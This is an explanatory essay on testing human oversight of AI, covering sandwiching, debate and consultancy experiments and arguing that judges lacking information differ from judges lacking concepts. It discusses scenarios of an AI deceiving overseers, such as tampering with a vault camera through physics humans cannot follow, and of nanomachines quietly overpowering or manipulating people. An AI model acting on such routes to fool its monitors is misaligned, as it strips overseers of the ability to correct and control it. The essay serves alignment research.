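# Missing Information and Missing Concepts in Tests of Human Oversight of AI

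## How experiments make human judges weaker than the model

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. Developers already steer language models with human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. If the raters cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, training produces models that sound truthful but may not be, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

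Most proposed remedies use AI to help the human. The judge is the person or weaker model who must decide which answer is correct. The advocate is the stronger party, human or AI, that argues for an answer to the judge. Researchers want to know how often the judge reaches the right answer.

Human oversight of AI is hard to test because the experimenter needs a judge who cannot answer the question alone, so that the effect of the advocate's help can be measured, but also needs to know the correct answer to mark the judge's verdict. If a model surpasses every human at a task, there may be no one who can supply that answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) traces the difficulty to the definition of the problem, because the tasks that call for scalable oversight are the ones that humans struggle to evaluate. Unlike medical advice and policy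 reports, board games avoid this difficulty because they have a clear result. The Go program AlphaGo Zero probably plays moves that top players could not reliably recognize as good, but anyone can see who won.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021), then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, suggested getting around the difficulty by choosing a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model, using the tools and procedures the researchers want to test, and tries to match the results that the more capable group would get. Cotra called this "sandwiching." In one example, people who cannot code train a model to write short programs, and the researchers compare it with a model that software engineers trained. In another, people who speak only English or only French oversee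 a translation model, and fluent speakers of both set the standard.

The design works only while some humans are still better than the model. Cotra's working assumption was that if techniques let weaker people match stronger ones in several domains and at several levels of ability, they have a good chance of still working once the model passes the best humans. Cotra also suggested checks for that stage, such as comparing a stock-picking model trained on analysts' feedback with one trained on what the market did over the following year.

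Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified it by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant built at the AI company Anthropic. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which require specialized knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about texts of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, although reading such a text takes 15 to 30 minutes.

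Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions in each condition. The researchers then dropped one person from each group because, without any help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY. Both scores were well above the model's, and a sandwiching experiment needs judges who are weaker than the model. The table gives the accuracy of the remaining participants and of the model, in percent.

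| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote of four | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with an unreliable model beat both the model and their own unaided scores, but Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method safe for high-stakes use. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and the group votes on MMLU questions that reached the highest possible confidence were right only 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would not be available to anyone supervising a superhuman model.

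It is less clear how the gain came about. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts and found that MMLU conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when they ended in a correct answer and 5.6 when they ended in a wrong one. They suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. That strategy can raise a score without participants weighing any arguments. Harder questions would also produce longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that participants used this strategy, and it did not appear on QuALITY.

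Sandwiching remains in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people without software expertise who supervise a model as it drafts a program's requirements.

### Debate and consultancy

Bowman's participants could question the model however they liked. Later experiments mostly used a fixed format. In a **debate**, two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge, and each can attack the other's claims. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the procedure for AI in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. In a **consultancy**, one advocate argues alone. The experimenter assigns that advocate the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and the judge does not know which.

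The experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time. A judge who always believes the advocate therefore scores 50%, the same as a judge who guesses in a debate. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a single expert tries to persuade a person who cannot check the claims. In a milder variant, open consultancy, the advocate chooses which answer to defend.

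The rules also determine how much effort a judge puts in. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who asks for two more rounds and then puts 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25; with 90% on the wrong answer, the score is about −3.4. Judges therefore do best on average by reporting their real degree of confidence, and by stopping when another round would teach them too little to justify its cost.

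### The QuALITY questions

A test of this kind needs many questions that a judge cannot answer alone but whose answers are certain. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that such repeatable settings are hard to find, and that reading comprehension with a judge who has not seen the story became a common substitute. Much of the evidence on debate with human judges therefore rests on a single dataset.

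Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built the *QuALITY* dataset to test language models on long documents. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), and most are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. The team hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read the texts in full and write questions with four answer options. One of the harder questions asks how a woman named Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The answer is that she regrets reacting before she had watched all of it.

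Two groups of annotators then tested every question. In the speed test, five people each had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, then 5 seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. In the untimed test, three to five people read the whole text before answering. They also said whether the question was clear and had a single best answer. The official answer is the one that a majority chose, counting the writer's choice as one vote. The team discarded questions without a majority answer and questions that most untimed readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620.

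Of these, 3,360 form the hard subset, QuALITY-HARD. It contains the questions that most annotators got wrong when given 45 seconds, but for which the majority of untimed readers gave the official answer. Writers earned a bonus for each such question, which encouraged them to write questions that skimming would not solve. To estimate how well people do with unlimited time, Pang and colleagues gave each of 367 questions to three new readers. The majority answer matched the official one on 93.5% of these questions and on 89.1% of the hard ones among them.

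Michael and colleagues filtered the questions further for their debate experiments. QuALITY-HARD can include questions that a minority of untimed readers got wrong, but they kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly. About three fifths of their questions had three such readers, and the rest had five. They also restricted their results to questions that, according to those readers, needed more than a sentence or two of context, since a single quotation might settle the others. They then cut the four answer options to the correct one and the wrong one that untimed readers had most often named as the best distractor.

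### Hidden text, short time and unknown facts

Researchers have made judges weaker on purpose in three main ways.

In hidden-text experiments, the advocates read the source and the judge does not. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who took turns as advocates and judges. In a debate, each advocate could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of software-verified quotations. A full round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The penalty for extra rounds mattered because, given enough rounds, advocates could have quoted the whole story. The stories were fictional and obscure, so general knowledge helped little, and in 91% of debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful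 Answers*, used the same restriction with language models as advocates and both people and models as judges. They also kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. In both studies, judges of the strongest advocates did better with debate than with consultancy.

Other experiments show the judge the whole text but limit the time to read it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a complete story, a short argument for each of two answers, and excerpts supporting each argument. One question was about what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The correct answer was that Pond did not expect anyone at a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The argument for the wrong answer was based on his behavior at a banquet where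 he received a gold watch, and on his indifference to symbols of prestige. The excerpts made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. A follow-up by the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit.

Parrish and colleagues conceded that the time limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked, although pilot runs with limits of 60 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same results. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges who can skim a story may learn enough from it to pay little attention to the advocates. They therefore prefer to hide the text, so that the judge depends on what the advocates say, as a person would when facing a system that knows far more.

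Experimenters can also weaken judges without restricting their access to the text or their time, by choosing questions whose facts they do not know. The MMLU half of Bowman's experiment did this in part, but its participants already knew many of the answers. Recchia and colleagues looked for harder material. They gave each of 192 people four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants could consult GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

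Before the conversation, participants were right 55% of the time, so the questions did put them close to guessing. Afterwards they reached 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave the correct answer this time. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

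In all of these experiments, the judge lacks information, whether unread pages, missing minutes or facts never learned, but still has the understanding of an ordinary educated adult. A person who has not read the story about Si Pond knows what humility is, and would see why the scene in the bar matters as soon as someone quoted it. Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking the necessary information but "otherwise as capable" as the advocates, and they note that future models may surpass their supervisors in ways other than knowing more of the relevant facts. Michael and colleagues likewise say they address only "a limited notion of expertise gap."

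The situation that worries researchers may be a different one, in which a future model reasons with concepts that no human has. A judge could then read everything the model has read, with no time limit, and still not see what its argument depends on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that current oversight methods assume a single person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly. A judge without the necessary concepts might be unable to do this for any part that depends on them. It is therefore unclear whether a judge who lacks information is a fair model of one who lacks concepts, and in particular whether the experiments overstate how well people would recognize a correct argument when they lack the concepts it uses.

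## The difference between a missing fact and a missing concept

If a judge is missing information, someone can point out the unseen fact, and the judge will understand it and how it bears on the question. A judge who is missing a concept has no category for what the argument depends on, so seeing the evidence does not help by itself.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary case that can involve either a missing fact or a missing concept. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery that its owners do not fully understand, and the owners check on the diamond through a camera. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. A human operator who wants to fool a human observer thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. The observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes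 the diamond is safe. The observer is mistaken, but could understand the plan if the operator explained it. Now suppose the AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that depends on physics the observer does not understand. The observer could study every action the AI took and still see nothing wrong with any of them.

Logicians and economists draw a similar line between uncertainty and unawareness. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* discusses one kind of model in which an agent who is unaware of a proposition cannot contemplate a world where it is true or a world where it is false. Unawareness therefore differs from disbelief. A doctor who is certain that a germ is not resistant to a drug has considered resistance and given it a probability of zero, while a doctor who has never encountered the idea of resistance has not given it any probability. *A partial-state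 space model of unawareness* (2024) captures this with a rule that anyone aware of an event is also aware of its opposite.

### A map between two world-models

A world-model is the set of things and events in terms of which a person or an AI represents the world. Christiano has written the human one as W = (S, P, Ω, O), with these parts:

- S is the set of possible histories of the world, described in the person's own terms, for example as solid objects that move around.
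- P is a probability distribution over S. It covers both how things probably start out and how they tend to change.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O is a function that gives the observation each history would produce.

A person who observes ω keeps only the histories s that would have produced it, weights them by P, and answers questions using the resulting distribution, P(s | O(s) = ω).

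The AI has its own world-model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). The AI and the person see the same videos, so Ω is the same, but the histories in S′ may consist of different things. For example, a person may count the objects in a bag, while the AI represents small parts that move continuously. To answer a person's questions honestly, the AI needs a map c: S′ → S from its own description to the person's. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the position of the diamond. The person has a single variable for it, with values such as "inside the vault," "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country." The AI has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The map converts the set of points where the diamond is into whichever of the person's values fits.

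The map c usually discards information. If the AI represents bacteria and the person does not, c drops everything about which bacteria live where. The person describes Alice as "sick," and to them sickness comes and goes unpredictably. The effects of the bacteria look like noise to the person, although the AI can predict many of them. If the person also had no concept of sickness, Alice's cough would look like noise too.

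When information is missing, S contains the histories that the judge needs to tell apart, but the judge's observation fits more than one of them. A better observation, such as a quotation from a hidden story, rules some of them out. When a concept is missing, two of the AI's histories up to the present will lead to different results, but c maps them to the same history, or to histories that differ only in details the judge considers irrelevant. The judge may be able to see such a detail and describe it accurately, but nothing in P connects it to the result, because the connection depends on something that c discarded.

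The two are easy to confuse, as in the example of a hacked camera. Suppose the AI can distinguish a room with a cat in it from an empty room whose camera shows a recording of a cat. The map c also distinguishes these cases, because people know what a hacked camera is. Christiano worries that training might produce an AI that skips c and works out what a person would conclude from the video. Such an AI would report a cat in both cases. The person in this example is missing information, even if the AI represents the room in a way that is alien to people.

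A good map may not always exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a map from a new model of the world to an old one, so that an agent could keep pursuing goals defined in the old terms. The map assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, which allows for states with no exact counterpart.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a translation is guaranteed. It considers two agents who make the same predictions about a set of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses, only if two conditions hold. The observations must be independent of one another once the first agent's variable is known, and each observation alone must be enough to determine that variable. The temperature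 of a gas at equilibrium is an example. It can be determined from any large portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion carry no information about another. An AI that tracked the molecules would therefore have the information needed to answer a question about temperature.

The theorem gives some reason to expect that an AI can translate into many human concepts. It is less reassuring about AI concepts that people lack, because it assumes that both agents already make the same predictions. A judge who attributes the effects of bacteria to chance does not make the same predictions as an AI that represents bacteria. Christiano still tentatively concluded that what c discards is probably not the most serious danger.

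### Three ways for a judge to fail

Christiano's map compares a person with an AI. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, look more closely at the person who gives feedback. They use some of the same letters for different things. A trajectory, ξ, is everything that happens while the AI acts. The observation map O gives what the person sees of it, O(ξ). The feature set Ω contains the high-level properties that the person cares about, such as whether a computer program is valid. For each feature ω in Ω, λ(ξ)(ω) is the strength with which the feature is truly present, and ε(o)(ω) is the strength that the person believes it to have after seeing observation o. If R(ω) is how much the person likes the feature, the true value of the trajectory and the value that the person reports are

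G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω)

G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) · R(ω)

with both sums taken over all the features in Ω. The feedback is misleading when the beliefs ε differ from the true strengths λ in a way that changes the total.

A judge can make a mistake because they do not see the relevant part of the trajectory. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. They knew what grasping was, and would have seen the mistake from the side. Lang and Forré use the term "pure partial observability" for settings in which the information is absent from the observation, so even superhuman ability could not extract it. They suggest such settings for early research because neither the person nor the AI can then recover the missing information from the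 observation. Hidden-text experiments are close to this before the advocates have said anything.

A judge can also see the whole trajectory and misjudge a feature of it. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person reviews blocks of code for four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but contains a vulnerability, so its true feature strengths are λ = (1, 0, 0, 1). The reviewer misses the vulnerability and believes they are ε = (0, 0, 0, 1). If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback doesn't show how much they dislike vulnerabilities. It is even compatible with the reviewer liking them, so a system trained on it could learn to write unsafe code. If the reviewer also sees a block with a vulnerability they do notice, researchers who know what the reviewer believed about each block can work out how much the reviewer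 dislikes vulnerabilities, even though the reviewer still misses the one in the first block.

The remaining possibility, which Lang and Forré do not model, is that the feature is not in Ω. The third difficulty they list is that people may be unable to say how much they value each feature, which concerns R. Because they define value as a sum over Ω, a feature outside Ω adds nothing to either the true value or the reported one, so the equations show no error.

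To fit missing concepts into the framework, Ω has to contain every category the judge thinks with, including those with R(ω) = 0. A doctor may only want the patient to recover and not care about drug resistance for its own sake, but without that category the doctor cannot get from a test result to the right belief about recovery. A missing concept can therefore produce a wrong belief about a familiar feature, and the answer looks the same as an ordinary mistake. The difference shows when someone points to the evidence. A reviewer who has overlooked a vulnerability will usually recognize it once a colleague points to the line, but a doctor who has never heard of resistance will ask what the test result has to do with the patient's recovery.

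| What goes wrong | In Lang and Forré's terms | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge does not see the trajectory | O(ξ) leaves out the relevant part | A robot hand in front of a ball | Showing the missing part |
| The judge misjudges a feature | ε differs from λ although the judge has seen all of ξ | An overlooked vulnerability in code | More time, or someone pointing to it |
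| The judge lacks the feature | The feature is not in Ω (an extension of their theory) | Bacteria, for someone without the idea | Learning the concept |

The remedy for overlooked vulnerabilities does not work for missing features. To correct for a reviewer's mistakes, researchers need at least some observations in which the reviewer believes the feature is present. A reviewer who has no concept of the feature cannot provide any, even if researchers collect more feedback of the same kind.

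Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions in work on awareness. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish attending to something, having the concepts needed to conceive of it, and being able to process it. In their example of inattention, taken from a Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory does not consider the significance of the dog's doing nothing in the night-time until Holmes points it out. A single remark is enough because Gregory already knows what dogs are and what they usually do when a stranger arrives. Judges who have only 90 seconds with a story may misjudge its features because they fail to attend to them or to process them, even if they have all the concepts they need.

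### Evidence in view that a judge cannot use

Someone who lacks a concept can have the evidence in plain sight and still be unable to use it. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of information, does not capture this. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else.

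Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer. They represent the observer by a predictive family V, the set of rules that the observer can use to turn evidence X into a prediction about an outcome Y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the average surprise at the true outcome under the best rule in V:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that rule f gives to outcome y after seeing x. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the observer sees no evidence. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

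I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

V must include the option of ignoring the evidence, so I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information. The measure is still used in machine learning. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how data can contain a lot of information but little that an observer restricted to linear rules can use, when the data encode the answer in a highly nonlinear form.

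In these terms, a judge with missing information has a rule in V that can use X but has not been given X. A judge with a missing concept has been given X, but no rule in V makes use of it, so I_V is zero even though X is informative by Shannon's measure.

Processing the evidence X can also increase the usable information it carries about Y, whereas by a standard theorem no computation on X can increase the Shannon information it carries about Y. For example, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information to it, but makes it readable to a person.

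The difference affects how an advocate can help a judge. If the judge can read the whole text and the advocate knows nothing beyond it, the argument adds no evidence. It can help only by making the judge's evidence more usable, and it has to end in a form the judge has a rule for interpreting. If the text is hidden from the judge, the advocate can help more easily by quoting the passage that settles the question. An improvement in a hidden-text experiment may therefore come from the facts the advocate supplies, so it does not show how much an argument would help a judge who already had the facts but could not interpret them.

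I_V does not show whether V is too small because of limited computing power or missing concepts. A codebreaker without the key, for example, knows exactly what a cipher is and lacks only computing power. Epiplexity, a newer measure, has the same limitation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines it as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, separate from what remains random to that observer. A series of illnesses might contain much structure for one observer and look almost entirely random to another, but epiplexity would not show whether the second observer lacked computation or concepts.

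### A worked example

Suppose a patient has an infection, and the germ is resistant to the standard drug with probability 0.5. The drug fails if the germ is resistant and works otherwise. A test strip turns blue to indicate a resistant germ and stays white to indicate a non-resistant one, and it is right 90% of the time. Two judges have to predict whether the drug will work.

The first judge knows what resistance is and what the strip tests for. Without the strip, this judge can only guess and is right 50% of the time. With the strip, accuracy rises to 90%. The second judge has never heard of resistance. This judge can correctly report the color of the same strip but has no reason to connect the color with the drug, so accuracy stays at 50%.

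The usable information in the strip can be calculated. Before the strip is shown, both judges have 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome. The first judge's remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂(0.9) − 0.1 log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the strip gives this judge about 0.53 bits. The second judge's V contains only rules that ignore the strip, so the usable information is zero. The Shannon information is 0.53 bits in both cases, since the strip and the germ are the same.

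If an experimenter hides the strip from the first judge, both judges score 50%. When both can see the strip, the first judge scores 40 percentage points higher. Researchers who used the first judge to stand in for the second would therefore greatly overestimate how much the second gains from seeing the evidence. The example is deliberately extreme, because the second judge gets no explanation, asks no questions and has no experience with the strip.

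Experience alone can make a large difference. Suppose that the second judge looks at five past cases, each with the color of the strip and whether the drug worked. The judge considers two rules, "blue means the drug will fail" and "blue means the drug will work," and adopts the one that fits most of the cases. Each case fits the right rule with probability 0.9, so the probability that at least three of the five do is

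0.9⁵ + 5 · 0.9⁴ · 0.1 + 10 · 0.9³ · 0.1² ≈ 0.991

The judge finds the right rule 99.1% of the time and is then correct for 90% of new patients. The other 0.9% of the time, the judge adopts the wrong rule and is correct for only 10% of new patients. Overall accuracy is 0.991 × 0.9 + 0.009 × 0.1, or about 89%.

| Past cases seen | Right rule found (%) | Accuracy on new patients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 (a guess) | 50.0 |
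| 1 | 90.0 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 87.8 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 89.3 |

Feedback on outcomes can partly replace a concept. After five cases the second judge performs almost as well as the first, without knowing that germs can be resistant to anything. A high score therefore does not prove that a judge has understood the argument. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could in principle have learned which kinds of claims to trust without understanding the subject any better.

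The learned rule is only a partial replacement because it holds only under familiar conditions. If the hospital switches to another drug, the first judge knows that the strip was designed for the old one and may no longer be informative, but the second judge has no reason to stop following the color.

The example also makes the learning easy by giving the judge a single detail to consider. Suppose the judge instead records 20 details of each case, such as the patient's hair color and the day of the week, each with two possible values. The strip is one of them, and the other 19 are unrelated to the outcome and vary like coin flips. Each irrelevant detail has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all five outcomes, in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (15/16)¹⁹, or about 71%. The strip itself matches all five outcomes only 59% of the time. Five cases are therefore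 far too few to identify the strip reliably, whereas a judge with the concept would know which detail to look at. The judge also needs to see the outcomes, which may not be available for a superhuman model's work.

### Where the line blurs

The second judge also exposes an ambiguity in the definition of usable information, because the result depends on how much learning V allows for. The formula always uses the best rule in V, as if the observer had already found it. If V includes both rules about the blue strip, the usable information is 0.53 bits before the judge has seen any past cases, even though the judge's accuracy is still 50%. For the strip to count as useless, with zero usable information, V has to be limited to the rules the judge would apply now.

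Given enough time, a judge may build the missing concept. Christiano and colleagues point out that individuals extend their world-models by reading, studying and considering arguments, and that humanity does so by making observations and testing hypotheses. They call all of this "doing science." A judge with a week and a medical textbook could learn what resistance is, and would then find the strip as useful as the first judge does. For concepts of this sort, lacking the concept is much the same as lacking the time to learn it.

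Learning other concepts may take more time than anyone has. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training a neural network could produce some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than any process that people can follow. In their example, a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. Teaching experiments have begun to test whether people can learn such concepts from a machine that already has them.

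Acquiring a concept, even quickly, is a different process from learning a fact. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a patient who is considering three diseases, A, B and C. The doctor calls to say that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that C2 has been ruled out. The ordinary rule for updating beliefs requires a prior probability for what one learns, and the patient never had one for C1 or C2. In the proposed solution, the patient first extends the old beliefs to cover the new possibilities and then updates in the usual way. If each disease had a probability of one third and the patient divides C equally between its variants, the results are 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C1. But the patient's earlier beliefs do not determine how to divide C, and a different division would give different results. A judge in a hidden-text experiment who reads a new quotation only needs to update,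 without first extending any beliefs.

People can also suspect that they are missing a concept. The agents in *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) can allow for propositions they have no name for yet, and when they become aware of a new proposition, they match it to one of these placeholders. If an agent had given no probability to the existence of such propositions, the theory does not constrain what the agent should believe after becoming aware of one. Christiano notes that a person who knows nothing about bacteria can still think something odd is making Alice cough. A judge in this position may be unable to predict what will happen to Alice, but has a reason to ask questions and to distrust an advocate who claims that nothing unusual is happening.

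Finally, a judge may have a concept that is only roughly right. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party, "miasma was present" is a reasonable translation of what the AI knows, because the word refers to whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone had instead poisoned each guest, the people would still infer miasma, and they would be wrong. Judges with a rough concept could do well on ordinary questions, where a better concept would lead to the same answer, but fail when someone has arranged the evidence to exploit the difference.

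## The case that restricted judges are a fair stand-in

Three separate arguments support treating restricted judges as a fair model of the people who will oversee advanced AI, even granting that a missing fact differs from a missing concept. The first is that people will fail mainly because checking takes too long, so a judge who is short of time or text has the right handicap. The second is that people can judge a plan they do not understand by consequences they do understand. The third comes from the theory of debate, in which a judge has to check only the one step the advocates end up disputing.

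### The cost of checking

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) describes AIs that take a great many actions. A person could eventually understand any one of them, but only by spending far more time on it than the developer can spare. In this situation, oversight techniques are mainly a way to get better checks from the same amount of human time. Shlegeris regards it as more central than the situation that discussions of scalable oversight often start from, in which a very powerful AI's actions have properties too subtle for any human to understand.

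Suppose a developer employs 1,000 reviewers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and its AIs take 100 million actions a year. The reviewers have 2 million hours in total, or 72 seconds per action. If one action takes a person three months to understand, that is a small fraction of the total time but far more than the 72 seconds available per action.

Some actions may be so subtle that checking one would cost more than the whole project. Shlegeris accepts that in those cases it makes no difference whether people could understand the actions in principle. But Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from the first AIs able to transform society, which may not be much smarter than people. Such an AI could easily take a dangerous action that a reviewer with 72 seconds would miss, but it seems implausible that it could take one that the developer would miss even after spending its entire budget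 on checking.

If this is right, time limits like the one in Bowman's experiment are a realistic handicap for judges, and so is hiding a text that a supervisor would have no time to read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) let the advocates show the judge small parts of the material, because a question might concern a 10-gigapixel image or the whole internet.

In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two programs that could see a handwritten digit took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which had to decide which program had named the digit correctly. OpenAI, where the three then worked, called the hidden image "a stand-in for information beyond human scale." The classifier had already learned to recognize all ten digits from scattered pixels, so it lacked information about the image but knew every category it needed. Irving and colleagues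 said they gave the programs more information than the judge, rather than better reasoning, because existing systems were mostly weaker than people.

The time available for each check also depends on how many checks a developer needs. Shlegeris points out that larger models might learn from fewer examples, in which case developers could make fewer training judgments and take much more care over each. If 10,000 judgments were enough in the illustration above, reviewers could spend 200 hours on each. Shlegeris therefore imagines researchers who can judge a few actions themselves, slowly and at great expense. This suggests experiments that give judges anything from minutes to weeks. Shlegeris proposes measuring how the quality of oversight changes with the resources used, for example when people search code for planted vulnerabilities.

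A commenter on Shlegeris's post asked what it means to understand an action, and whether anyone can understand an AI's left turn in a maze without understanding its whole route. The reply gave the example of an AI that submits a change to a program. A reviewer has to understand the purpose of the change, some of the surrounding code and the tests the AI ran well enough to rate the change and notice if it is harmful. The reviewer does not need to know the best possible solution.

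In ordinary code, this context consists of more facts of a kind the reviewer already understands. If the change relies on a theory the reviewer has never encountered, the context includes that theory. Learning it also takes time, but reviewers can spread that time over many actions. A reviewer who spends 1,000 hours learning a theory and then checks 10,000 actions that use it adds only six minutes to each. The argument about reviewers' time therefore also applies to concepts that people can learn.

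The experiments represent missing concepts less well than missing information. A thousand reviewers can divide up a long activity log, but they cannot each learn a thousandth of a theory and reach a verdict together. Shlegeris distinguishes between oversight that produces too few judgments and oversight that produces them too late. Hiring more reviewers produces more judgments but does little to shorten the time one person needs to learn a theory, and the AIs may sit idle in the meantime. A judge who has read a third of a story can also use what happened in that third, whereas a student a third of the way through a course may not yet be able to interpret the evidence at all. Experiments with half-read stories could therefore overestimate how well people judge after a fraction of the study they need.

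The argument also depends on how capable the AIs are, which developers can partly control. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) recommends first handing over safety research to AIs that are not qualitatively more capable than the best human experts, partly because such AIs are easier to oversee on a given task. But it also describes the work these AIs would do as open-ended and conceptual, with results that people cannot check effectively. And it warns that an AI that learned as well as top experts might become far superhuman in most fields, because it could train on much more data.

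The argument from cost applies well to a mistake described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. An AI that writes a test for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own) might name the file "scheming_test.py," which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it, but would understand the problem as soon as someone mentioned it. The same paper lists arguments that humans cannot follow as a separate danger, and predicts that AI-written safety assessments will drift toward unfamiliar concepts. A larger budget helps with these problems only if people can learn the concepts in time.

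### Judging a plan by its consequences

Christiano's argument applies even to concepts that people never learn. Suppose an AI's plan involves building tiny machines that have no counterpart in people's model of the world. When the AI describes the early stages of the plan in human terms, people appear to be in control, but the machines could easily overpower them, and computers made of such machines are steering the future. People who ask whether they are in control get the wrong answer. They may even be wrong about whether they are free to think for themselves, because the machines could be manipulating them.

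Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but later concluded that it probably isn't, provided that people can otherwise keep up with the AI. People can put off evaluating the machines as long as they stay safe, continue to think well, and have an AI that keeps their options open and eventually does what they decide. If their thinking goes well, they will learn about the machines in time and can then judge whether they were really in control.

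The machines can spoil that thinking only if they have some effect that people can describe. Suppose they slightly alter seemingly random events in people's brains, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. An AI that understands this could report that the events all favor paperclips. People would then know that something was wrong, even if they had no idea how the machines worked.

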